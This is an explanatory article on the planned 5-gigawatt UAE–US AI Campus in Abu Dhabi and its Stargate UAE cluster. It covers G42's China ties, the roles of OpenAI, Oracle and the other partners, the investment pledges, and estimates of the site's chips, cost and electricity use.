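# OpenAI and the 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi

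## The companies and plans behind the campus before May 2025

The UAE–US AI Campus is a planned 5-gigawatt group of data centers in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI computers. The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster for two American companies to operate: OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Oracle, which sells software and cloud computing. In May 2025, Emirati and American officials announced the campus during a visit by President Donald Trump, and Bloomberg reported OpenAI's part in it. The companies planned to complete the first 200 megawatts of the cluster by the end of 2026.

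Most of the parties knew one another well by May 2025. OpenAI and G42 had been partners since 2023, an Abu Dhabi fund had invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI had already tried to interest the US government in 5-gigawatt data centers.

### Data centers, watts and tenants

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. Most of the work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia makes the GPUs in highest demand. Training produces a model by adjusting it using huge quantities of data, and inference is running the finished model to answer people's requests.

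The industry states the size of data centers in watts, the rate at which they use electricity. (A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts.) Two halls with the same floor area can hold very different amounts of computing, because the power supplied to each rack of computers varies. AUH6, a data center that opened in Abu Dhabi in 2024, can supply up to 17.5 kilowatts per rack, but the same company's Abu Dhabi sites average about 8, as Barakat (2025) reported in a profile for S&P Global. Chip counts go out of date as each generation of chips outperforms the last. Electricity is also often the hardest thing for a developer to obtain, and the figure in watts is how much the utility has to supply day and night.

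A data center's power capacity gives a rough estimate of how many chips it can run. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, equated a 30-megawatt data center with about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the surrounding equipment. Some published capacity figures cover only IT power, the electricity that the computers can draw, while others include cooling and losses. Announcements do not always specify which figure they use.

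AI companies often rent this capacity. A developer building on such a scale usually has to borrow, and lenders want to know who will pay the rent. An anchor tenant is a large customer whose commitment to rent capacity makes a property project worth financing. The term is familiar from shopping malls, where a developer signs a department store first and uses that lease to raise money and attract smaller shops. The tenant gets space sooner than it could build it, without paying for the construction up front, and signing early gives it some say over design and price. In return, it may owe rent for years even if it has too few customers of its own to use the space. An anchor tenant need not own the site or fill it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Oracle to Help UAE Develop Massive Data Center* applied the term to OpenAI in May 2025 and cited a source who expected several firms to share the 5 gigawatts.

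### G42, Khazna and MGX

G42 was founded in 2018. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, has chaired it since 2021, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy. He also controls the company, according to Wall Street Journal reporting reproduced in the IEEE Communications Society's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. G42's businesses include cloud computing, health care and driverless cars, and it developed Jais, an Arabic language model. The line between the company and the state is unclear. The Washington Institute describes G42 as, in essence, the arm that carries out the national AI strategy.

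G42's data centers belong to a subsidiary, Khazna. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, backed its creation in 2012. Khazna leases space wholesale, in large blocks to a few big customers. Barakat notes that this suits cloud companies that need room quickly and do not want to build their own data centers. In 2021 G42 and the telecoms group e& agreed to merge their data centers into Khazna, with 60 percent for G42 and 40 percent for e&. G42 then bought out e& in a deal worth $2.2 billion, Data Center Dynamics reported. In March 2025 Khazna Data Centers (2025) announced two new minority shareholders, the American investment firm Silver Lake and an Abu Dhabi fund called MGX. CSIS estimated that Khazna had 360 megawatts of capacity across 24 sites at the start of that year. A 5-gigawatt campus would have about fourteen times that capacity.

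MGX is the investor in the group. Abu Dhabi launched it in March 2024 to invest in AI, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners and Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman, as The National (2024) reported. CSIS puts its expected eventual size at $100 billion. By the spring of 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon chaired both the developer's parent company and a fund that had invested in the developer and in its most likely big tenant. Lenders normally treat an anchor tenant's signature as an independent judgment that a project is sound, but these ties meant the tenant was not fully independent.

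### G42's ties to China

G42 wanted American chips, but its history with Chinese companies was an obstacle. Its data centers contained equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer under US sanctions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it worked on vaccine production with China's state-owned Sinopharm and on virus detection with BGI, a Chinese genetics company that the US Defense Department has blacklisted for military links. In March 2023, it partnered with BGI again to sequence Emirati genomes. G42's investment arm also held a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the Washington Institute put the stake at about $100 million.

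The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips because they have military and intelligence uses as well as commercial ones, and because its lead in them is one of its main advantages over China. The controls also cover sales to third countries, since someone in China could use a chip in Abu Dhabi remotely. Shipping these chips to the UAE therefore required an export license, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular country and user.

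American pressure on G42 grew during 2023. White House officials reportedly brought up the company with Sheikh Tahnoon in June. According to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarized, the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess G42, and the Emiratis learned partly through him what Washington wanted changed. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2023).

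In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to its Entity List of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. The committee's summary of his request, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), also names OpenAI, Microsoft and Dell as companies whose dealings with G42 left them open to Chinese theft of their technology. G42 categorically denied the allegations, according to The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). A month later Xiao went further than he had in December. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) quotes him as saying, "All of our China investments that were previously made are already divested."

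G42 seems to have removed its Chinese hardware. One G42 representative told the CSIS team that the company had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost a good part of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei machines being removed. Microsoft was by then an investor in G42 and so not a neutral source, but its account means the evidence doesn't rest on G42's word alone.

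The claim about investments holds up less well. In July 2024 it emerged that G42's China fund had passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. Amwal Al Ghad's *Abu Dhabi’s Lunate takes over G42’s China fund* listed ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com among the fund's holdings. G42 could truthfully tell Washington that it no longer owned them, but Tahnoon also oversaw the company that now did. CSIS called the transfer "more of a reorganization than true divestment". The UAE government had paid travel costs for some members of the CSIS delegation, so CSIS had no obvious reason to be harsh.

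A more serious allegation surfaced in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* reported that it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, described the story as unconfirmed, even though it called for the US government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

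G42's first large reward for turning away from China was an investment from Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) announced on 15 April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use of AI, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The text is not public, but CSIS cites reporting that it forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces.

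Khazna and G42 then began building three data centers for Microsoft in the UAE, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. In late 2024 the US government reportedly licensed the export of H100 chips to a site Microsoft operated in the country. Under this arrangement, Microsoft ran the computers and was accountable to the US government for them, while its Emirati partners supplied the building and the power.

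### OpenAI's plans for 5 gigawatts

OpenAI partnered with G42 before Microsoft invested in the company, and on a much smaller scale. On 18 October 2023 the two companies announced a partnership to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati banks, energy companies, hospitals and public services. In the release's one sentence about infrastructure, G42 (2023) said it would prioritize its own AI capacity for OpenAI's regional inference on Microsoft's Azure data centers. The release gave no size or price and did not mention training. Bloomberg reported that year that OpenAI had also talked to G42 about money for a new chip venture.

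In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It did not name the investors, but Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, listed the Emirati firm MGX among them, alongside Microsoft, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

By then OpenAI was looking for far more computing power than anyone had put in one place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended a White House meeting on AI infrastructure in September 2024, and the company afterwards gave Biden administration officials a paper on the benefits of 5-gigawatt data centers, *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024). OpenAI estimated that one such campus would cover 30 million square feet, hold 2 million GPUs, cost $100 billion and bring in $40 billion a year. It based the size on the trend in how much computing the most advanced models need. It also projected jobs and growth for twelve American states as possible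 locations, and warned that money not invested in US-backed projects would go into Chinese ones.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* compared 5 gigawatts to the output of five nuclear reactors, or the needs of almost 3 million homes. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Microsoft's data centers worldwide totaled about 5 gigawatts at the start of that year. An OpenAI source told the outlet that OpenAI's 5-gigawatt figure was "illustrative", so it may never have been a specification.

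People in the power business doubted that OpenAI could build 5-gigawatt data centers. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American nuclear plant operator Constellation Energy, said that as an engineer he did not believe it was feasible. John Ketchum of the power company NextEra had said in June that some places in the US could fit one gigawatt, but that finding a site for five would take work. One difficulty is that a data center draws power all the time, whereas a grid's spare capacity exists to cover peaks. Alex de Vries, an energy researcher quoted in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024), asked, "How many grids have an entire Miami in spare capacity, all the time?"

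The UAE was better placed than most countries to supply the power. PwC, whose forecast CSIS used, expected the country to be able to generate 26.6 gigawatts by 2030 and to consume 21.2. When the CSIS team visited in late 2024, senior G42 executives said they thought they could build around 5 gigawatts of data centers in the UAE, mostly for running models rather than training them. They gave no date and named no customers beyond Microsoft. Khazna's chief executive was publicly forecasting at least 850 megawatts for the whole country by 2029, about a sixth as much. The 5-gigawatt figure was therefore in use in both San Francisco and Abu Dhabi before the end of 2024, though neither account shows that one side took it from the other.

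OpenAI launched Stargate with President Trump on 21 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

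Oracle's second role in the venture was to help build and run the computers. As a cloud provider, it equips data centers, often in buildings owned by others, and rents out the computing power. At a Texas site that OpenAI was going to use, for example, the company Crusoe was constructing buildings for Oracle to occupy.

All of Stargate's $500 billion was for the United States. Early in May 2025, OpenAI said it also wanted to build data centers with foreign governments. The first American Stargate campus was then due to reach 1.2 gigawatts, about a quarter of what G42 had in mind for Abu Dhabi.

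## The May 2025 report and the Stargate UAE agreement

On 15 May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi without naming the American companies involved. Bloomberg reported on 16 May that OpenAI was likely to be a main tenant. On 22 May OpenAI and five other companies announced Stargate UAE, which would take up 1 gigawatt of the site. They gave a date for only the first 200 megawatts. OpenAI did not announce that it would use all 5 gigawatts, although some accounts of the campus gave that impression.

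### 15 May: the two presidents unveil the campus

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling at Qasr Al Watan, a palace in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 10-square-mile campus that G42 would build and "several US companies" would help to operate. The campus would run on nuclear, solar and gas power and include a science park.

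The department reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and "approved cloud service providers", without naming any companies. From Abu Dhabi, they could respond quickly to customers up to 2,000 miles away, an area with nearly half the world's population. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centers and manage the cloud services. On those terms, G42 could own the data centers but needed American partners to run them.

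The release also announced the groundbreaking for a 1-gigawatt data center, apparently the "Phase 1" in its title. Stargate UAE, announced a week later, was the same size, so the companies were probably announcing a project that the two governments had already described.

It is less clear how much the governments had agreed by then. In the American release, both Lutnick and Sheikh Tahnoon refer to "today's agreement". The Emirati state news agency, WAM, published an altered version of the text as *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In that version, Tahnoon refers to the "unveiling" and Lutnick to the "announcement". It also omits Lutnick's sentence about strong security guarantees. An editor may have cut that sentence for length, since the Emirati text is shorter throughout, but replacing "agreement" with "unveiling of this campus" did not save space.

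According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the two countries signed an AI agreement that day. Bloomberg reported that officials were still negotiating possible AI deals during the visit. Both accounts can be true if the governments had signed a general framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and left specific deals for later.

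### 16 and 17 May: the Bloomberg report

Bloomberg published the first version of the report on Friday 16 May. Kachwala's summary for Reuters mentions OpenAI as an expected anchor tenant but not Oracle, which Bloomberg added in an update early on 17 May.

The sources were all anonymous because the plans were not yet public. OpenAI declined to comment, and Oracle, G42, MGX and the Commerce Department did not respond.

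Bloomberg cited an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter" who expected OpenAI to be one of the "primary anchor tenants". They cautioned that its participation was not final, but said a formal announcement might come soon. Two people said that Oracle was involved and would help develop at least part of the first phase. Two also said that the campus belonged to Stargate. Only one source said that several firms would share the 5 gigawatts, and only one said that MGX was considering joining and that more American partners might follow.

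The phrase "one of the primary anchor tenants" allows for other tenants, and the report gave no figure for OpenAI's share. But Digital Watch's *OpenAI, G42 plan world’s largest AI data facility* called OpenAI "the anchor tenant" and compared the full 5 gigawatts with the 1.2 gigawatts of OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Texas. Bloomberg had encouraged this reading to some extent by writing that the project would achieve a goal OpenAI had originally set for the United States, a 5-gigawatt data center, even though Bloomberg's own source expected other companies to take some of the space.

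### 22 May: six companies announce Stargate UAE

The six companies were G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco (an American maker of networking equipment) and SoftBank. Their joint release, available as SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), describes a 1-gigawatt cluster inside the 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due to go live in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also gives the 1-gigawatt and 200-megawatt figures. The cluster made up a fifth of the campus's planned capacity, and the 200 megawatts with a launch date made up 4 percent.

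Nobody had announced a user for the other 4 gigawatts. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it will build massive data centers in the UAE* (2025) reported that it was unclear which companies would build there. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion* (Brown, 2025) reported that Emirati leaders were looking for other tenants and that similar deals with American technology companies were likely. Within Stargate UAE itself, the partners had finalized only the first 200 megawatts.

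The table compares the claims in the report with the position on 22 May.

| Claim in the report of 16–17 May | Sources for it | Position on 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would be one of the primary anchor tenants | Several people | OpenAI would operate a 1-gigawatt cluster with Oracle; the companies announced no lease |
| OpenAI's participation was not final | The same people | OpenAI had joined publicly, but 800 of the 1,000 megawatts remained open |
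| Oracle would help develop at least part of the first phase | Two people | Oracle was a partner, as an operator; G42 would do the building |
| The campus was part of Stargate | Two people | Only the 1-gigawatt cluster carried the Stargate name |
| Several firms would share the 5 gigawatts | One person | Consistent with the announcement, but the other firms had no names yet |
| MGX was considering joining | One person | MGX was not among the six companies |

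The report proved largely accurate. MGX's absence doesn't contradict it, since the source had said only that the fund was considering the idea. MGX already had an indirect interest in the project through its minority stake in Khazna, G42's data center company.

The term "anchor tenant" is harder to check, because the companies described OpenAI as an operator. A company can be both operator and tenant, and there are signs that OpenAI was going to be. Cisco (2025) described its equipment as serving "OpenAI workloads", and Brown wrote that the Emiratis were seeking "other tenants", which implies that they already had one. But the companies did not publish a rent, a lease period or a minimum number of megawatts that OpenAI would have to pay for, which are the terms a lender would want to see.

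### Who would build, pay for, run and supply the cluster

G42's job was to build Stargate UAE. Brown reported that G42 also told the press it would fund the construction of the buildings. The New York Times, however, wrote that OpenAI "would build" the 1-gigawatt campus and called the arrangement a joint venture, but the companies' own releases describe a partnership or a consortium and assign the building work to G42.

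OpenAI and Oracle were to operate the cluster, but the joint release does not specify how they would divide the work. They may have intended the same arrangement as in the United States, with Oracle renting the computing power to OpenAI. The terms of 15 May reserved the campus for hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. OpenAI was mainly a customer of such companies, so this arrangement would also have fitted those terms.

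Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, then its latest, which combine GPUs with general-purpose processors. Shipping them still required US export permission. Cisco would supply the network linking the computers, along with security and monitoring tools. It promised "zero-trust" security, in which the network keeps checking users and devices, including those already inside it.

SoftBank had no stated task, though its chairman, Masayoshi Son, attended the ceremony and praised the project in a statement. SoftBank was responsible for finances in the American Stargate venture, but G42 had said it would pay for the buildings in Abu Dhabi.

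G42's promise covered construction, but the announcements did not specify who would buy the computer chips, which can cost more than the buildings that house them. The choice of buyer affects who carries the risk. If G42 bought the equipment, OpenAI could pay for computing as it used it, but if Oracle or OpenAI bought it, an American company would have billions of dollars of hardware in a building it did not own.

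The partners also described the cluster's users differently. OpenAI wrote that the cluster could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, spoke of connecting "every UAE government agency and commercial institution" to advanced AI models. Both descriptions are about inference, as is the joint release, which does not mention training. According to Brown, though, a server in Abu Dhabi would only slightly shorten the time it takes to send data to users in India and Africa.

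OpenAI also had a political reason for the project. Stargate UAE was the first partnership in OpenAI for Countries, a program to help foreign governments build AI data centers in coordination with Washington. The company wanted ten partnerships in the program's first phase and was sending its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, around Asia the following week to look for more. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) quoted Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global affairs, as saying the aim was to bring "as many countries as possible onto the U.S. rails".

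### How firm the commitments were

The six companies signed a memorandum of understanding, according to Cisco. Such a document records what the parties intend to do but usually does not oblige them to do it, and they negotiate binding contracts afterwards. Cisco wrote cautiously that the memorandum "envisions" a data center with a "target capacity" of 1 gigawatt, and warned its investors that the actual outcome might differ materially from its plans. OpenAI called the document an "agreement", and the joint release does not mention a memorandum.

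The first 200 megawatts were the most certain part of the plan, because they had a builder, funding for the buildings, two operators, a chip supplier and a deadline. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna later finished the two buildings for this phase and began commissioning. The next 800 megawatts had the same partners but no schedule. The remaining 4 gigawatts were based on the framework between the two governments and G42's hope of finding customers.

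Axios reported that the US government had approved the project. OpenAI thanked Trump for his support and wrote that it had developed the agreement in close coordination with the government. Despite this political backing, exporters still needed licenses for the chips.

### The promise to invest in the United States

In return for access to American chips, the UAE promised to invest in American data centers. Officials and companies described the size of this reciprocal investment in two different ways.

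The White House defined the UAE's commitment by capacity, saying the country would "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used almost the same words on social media that week. But in an interview in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, he described a "matching requirement" under which Gulf countries had to spend at least as much money in the United States as at home.

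The New York Times, citing OpenAI, reported that for every dollar G42 and its partners invested in the Emirates, they would invest an equal amount in OpenAI's American data centers. Axios also reported a dollar-for-dollar match, but for American AI infrastructure more broadly, "including Stargate". The written announcements contain no ratio. OpenAI listed "UAE investment into U.S. Stargate infrastructure" as one half of the partnership's "dual investments". According to the joint release, Emirati entities would "expand their investments" in American digital infrastructure, in projects such as Stargate.

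The two versions could produce very different results. If the rule is about capacity, each gigawatt built in Abu Dhabi requires another in the United States, no matter who pays for the one in Abu Dhabi. If the rule is about money, only the Emirati investors' spending has to be matched. For example, if G42 paid for the buildings in Abu Dhabi and an American company paid for the chips, G42 could match its own spending exactly and still finance only a fraction of a gigawatt in the United States.

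The only estimate available that May suggests such a gap. A source told Axios that the new Emirati investments, made through G42, could total $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion going to each country. OpenAI's 2024 estimate of $100 billion for a 5-gigawatt campus is $20 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $10 billion would pay for half a gigawatt. Either the source's estimate covered only part of Stargate UAE, or someone else was going to pay for the rest.

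It is also uncertain how much of the money was new. The UAE had already promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and the White House presented the AI agreement as supporting that commitment. MGX was already an investor in the American Stargate venture, and the May announcements did not make clear whether its existing stake would count toward the match. They also included no American site or deadline for the matching investment. Either way, OpenAI stood to gain computing power in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money for its data centers in the United States.

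### The offer of ChatGPT to the whole country

When the deal was announced, a claim that everyone in the UAE would get ChatGPT Plus for free spread much faster than news about the campus's power capacity. Plus was OpenAI's $20-a-month subscription, with priority at busy times and higher limits than the free version. Axios reported on 22 May that the Emirates would secure Plus subscriptions for the entire population. For 10 million people, that would have cost $2.4 billion a year at the list price.

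OpenAI's written announcement was much vaguer. OpenAI said the UAE would become "the first country in the world to enable ChatGPT nationwide", letting people across the country use the company's technology. It did not mention Plus, a price or personal subscriptions. Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, concluded that the claim appeared to rest on that one sentence from OpenAI, and found that the outlets repeating it had cited no direct source. The newspaper also noted that people in the UAE could already use the free and paid versions. Enabling ChatGPT nationwide therefore had to mean more than making it available, but OpenAI did not explain what else it meant.

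In the Gulf News article *Is ChatGPT Plus free in the UAE?*, Varghese expected ChatGPT to appear in government apps, schools and health care portals, where residents could use it without a subscription. In describing OpenAI for Countries, its general offer to governments, OpenAI similarly promised to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens" to improve health care, education and public services.

*ChatGPT Plus for everyone*, from the German technology news site Heise, called the free subscriptions an apparent hoax, which was too strong. Brown had reported that OpenAI itself said an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be free nationwide. OpenAI may have told reporters more than it put in writing. Then on 27 May, *OpenAI and UAE in talks for free ChatGPT Plus for all* (Combs, 2025), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, reported that the two sides were negotiating such an arrangement as part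 of Stargate UAE but had not reached a final deal. Combs relied on one unnamed source familiar with the country's AI strategy, and OpenAI declined to comment. Most likely, free subscriptions were under discussion and some outlets reported them as settled.

OpenAI was more explicit when it did make such an offer in Malta. Under a 2026 partnership with the country, citizens who complete a course on AI can use ChatGPT Plus for one year "at no cost to them", according to OpenAI's announcement.

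Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor, in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, that OpenAI and G42 were adapting ChatGPT to the local Arabic dialect and possibly to Emirati limits on speech. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI officials said this version was for government use. Residents would keep the global version, and OpenAI planned to tell them whenever Emirati law restricted an answer.

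## What 200 megawatts, 1 gigawatt and 5 gigawatts mean in chips, money and electricity

The companies announced Stargate UAE's size in megawatts and did not say how many chips it would use. Outside analysts estimate the first 200 megawatts at about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and $7.6 billion. The full 5 gigawatts, running at full power all year, would use about a quarter as much electricity as the UAE used in 2025. All these figures shift by a fifth or more depending on whether the companies' megawatts include power for cooling.

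### From megawatts to chips

Nvidia sells the GB300 as a rack, a cabinet of 72 GPUs that work together as one machine. The market research firm TrendForce estimated that each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 1,430 racks, or 103,000 chips, which TrendForce rounded to 1,400 racks and 100,000 chips. If the later buildings used the same racks, 1 gigawatt would power about 514,000 chips and 5 gigawatts about 2.6 million.

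A real data center would hold somewhat fewer chips, because network switches and storage also need electricity. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates the size of AI data centers around the world, adds 14 percent to the power of the servers to account for this, according to its *Methodology*. A 140-kilowatt rack then needs about 160 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts can power about 90,000 chips.

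Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* equates the same 200 megawatts to 253,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Dividing that by 103,000 GB300 chips implies that each does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Each also uses about as much power as an H100, since by the CSIS rule of thumb of 2 kilowatts per H100, 200 megawatts would have run 100,000 of the older chips.

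Epoch AI bases the comparison on peak speed, the number of 8-bit calculations per second listed on a chip's data sheet. An H100 can perform 1.979 quadrillion, so 253,000 H100-equivalents equal about 100,000 chips that perform 5 quadrillion each. Those round numbers suggest that Epoch AI also started from 100,000 chips.

The ratio of 2.5 is a better guide to training than to inference. Companies often run finished models with 4-bit numbers, which use less memory and are faster to process. The GB300 has a fast 4-bit mode that the H100 lacks, so its advantage in answering ChatGPT requests may be larger. The partners described Stargate UAE mainly as a place for inference.

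### Why 1 gigawatt would do eight times the computing

Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE will provide 2.02 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. That is eight times the computing capacity of the first 200 megawatts, using five times the power.

The difference comes from the other 800 megawatts. Subtracting the first block leaves about 1.77 million H100-equivalents, or 2,210 per megawatt, compared with 1,265 in the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore expects the later buildings to deliver about 75 percent more computing power per watt.

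When the chips in a data center are unknown, Epoch AI infers them from the opening date and the chips the owner is likely to have, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. Epoch therefore assigns a newer generation to buildings that open in 2028 than to those that open in 2026. If G42 filled the whole gigawatt with GB300s instead, the chips would provide only about 1.26 million H100-equivalents.

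The projection also depends on US export permission. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. Another 800 megawatts of GB300s would take about 411,000 chips, or about four years of that allowance. The 2028 date is realistic only if the US allows more chips a year or each new chip uses much more power, so that fewer are needed to use the 800 megawatts.

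### $30 billion or $38 billion

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $7.6 billion for 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for 1 gigawatt. It uses a fixed rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so these figures rise in proportion to power, unlike its computing figures. The rate includes $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility connections. Epoch AI applies the same rate to every generation of chips because their cost per watt has barely changed. The cost per H100-equivalent therefore falls from about $30,000 in the first two buildings to about $19,000 across the whole cluster.

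Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) gives a lower price, describing Stargate UAE as a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster without citing a source for the figure. The figure probably comes from a January 2026 speech by Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, who said the campus would cost "more than $30 billion to build", according to Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026).

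It is unclear what Al Olama's $30 billion figure covers. Cabral wrote of a "5-gigawatt Stargate UAE", which combines the name of the cluster with the size of the campus. But $30 billion for 5 gigawatts is $6 billion per gigawatt, half of Epoch AI's estimate for construction alone. Unless Al Olama was leaving out most of the cost, he must have meant something close to 1 gigawatt.

On that reading, $38 billion doesn't contradict him, since he said "more than" $30 billion. The two figures may also count power differently. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, because some of that power goes to cooling, which leaves fewer servers to buy. This would close the gap exactly, but a minister's round number is weak evidence that he was counting total site power. Local wages, tax breaks and the price G42 negotiates for its chips could also explain the difference,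 and a fixed rate per watt doesn't account for any of them.

Cabral reported that the estimate had risen by half from about $20 billion in the spring of 2025. This may not be a real increase, because the earlier figure may have left out the chips. The $20 billion that a source gave Axios that May covered Emirati investment in both countries, so at most $10 billion of it was for the UAE. That is close to the $12 billion that Epoch AI would allow for the land, buildings and connections of a 1-gigawatt cluster, and G42 had said it would fund the buildings.

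Those chips account for about two-thirds of the total cost. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as their "likely" owner. If G42 buys them, its bill for 1 gigawatt would be about $38 billion, compared with about $12 billion without them.

At the same rate, the full 5 gigawatts would cost $190 billion. In a 2024 paper for the White House, OpenAI estimated that a campus of that size would cost $100 billion.

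### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling capacity indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI buys satellite images and counts the cooling units outside the buildings and the fans on each unit. It then estimates how much heat the units can remove, using a statistical model it built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It checks the result against building permits, company statements and, where possible, the number of chips.

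Epoch AI's method of estimating a data center's power works well where there is plenty of evidence. It had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. It reports that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates can still change a lot, though. Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts in one version of its data and 946 in another.

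There is much less evidence for Abu Dhabi. When Epoch AI updated its entry on 23 November 2026, it had one high-resolution image of the site, taken on 16 November 2025. The image shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others. The entry lists the type of cooling as unknown, so Epoch AI can't have calculated its figures of 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt by counting fans. Those figures match the companies' own announcements. Epoch AI adds estimates of the chips, the cost and the dates.

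The entry still listed the site's working capacity as zero in late November. Two weeks later, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. The buildings provide room for the computers, but the estimate of 253,000 H100-equivalents also depends on which chips G42 installs and how many.

### Electricity over a year

A 5-gigawatt campus running at full load for a year (8,760 hours) would use 43.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours.

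At full capacity, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of current UAE electricity demand, according to the summary of *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), published by The National in October 2026. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (IT Business Net, 2026) cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's figure of 173 terawatt-hours for the country's demand in 2025. Running at 5 gigawatts all year, the campus would use 43.8 terawatt-hours, or 25.3 percent of that total, which is consistent with the estimate.

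IT Business Net's article is a paid newswire text and needs careful reading. It describes 5.2 terawatt-hours as more than 6. It also calculates that 100,000 chips need about 196 megawatts and concludes that this is why the partners chose 200. That reasoning is circular, because TrendForce had derived the 100,000 chips from the 200 megawatts. The national total is more reliable, since it comes from Wood Mackenzie.

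The quarter leaves out cooling if the 5 gigawatts are IT power. The US Department of Commerce announced "5GW of capacity for AI data centers", which could mean IT power or power for the whole site. Epoch AI treats the 1 gigawatt of Stargate UAE as IT power, and IT Business Net does the same for the whole campus. OpenAI's own 5-gigawatt design, described in a 2024 paper, seems to count power for the whole site. It allowed 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU, about 29 percent more than a GB300 chip needs in its rack, and the difference would be a normal allowance for cooling and losses. It remains unclear which measure G42 and the two governments meant.

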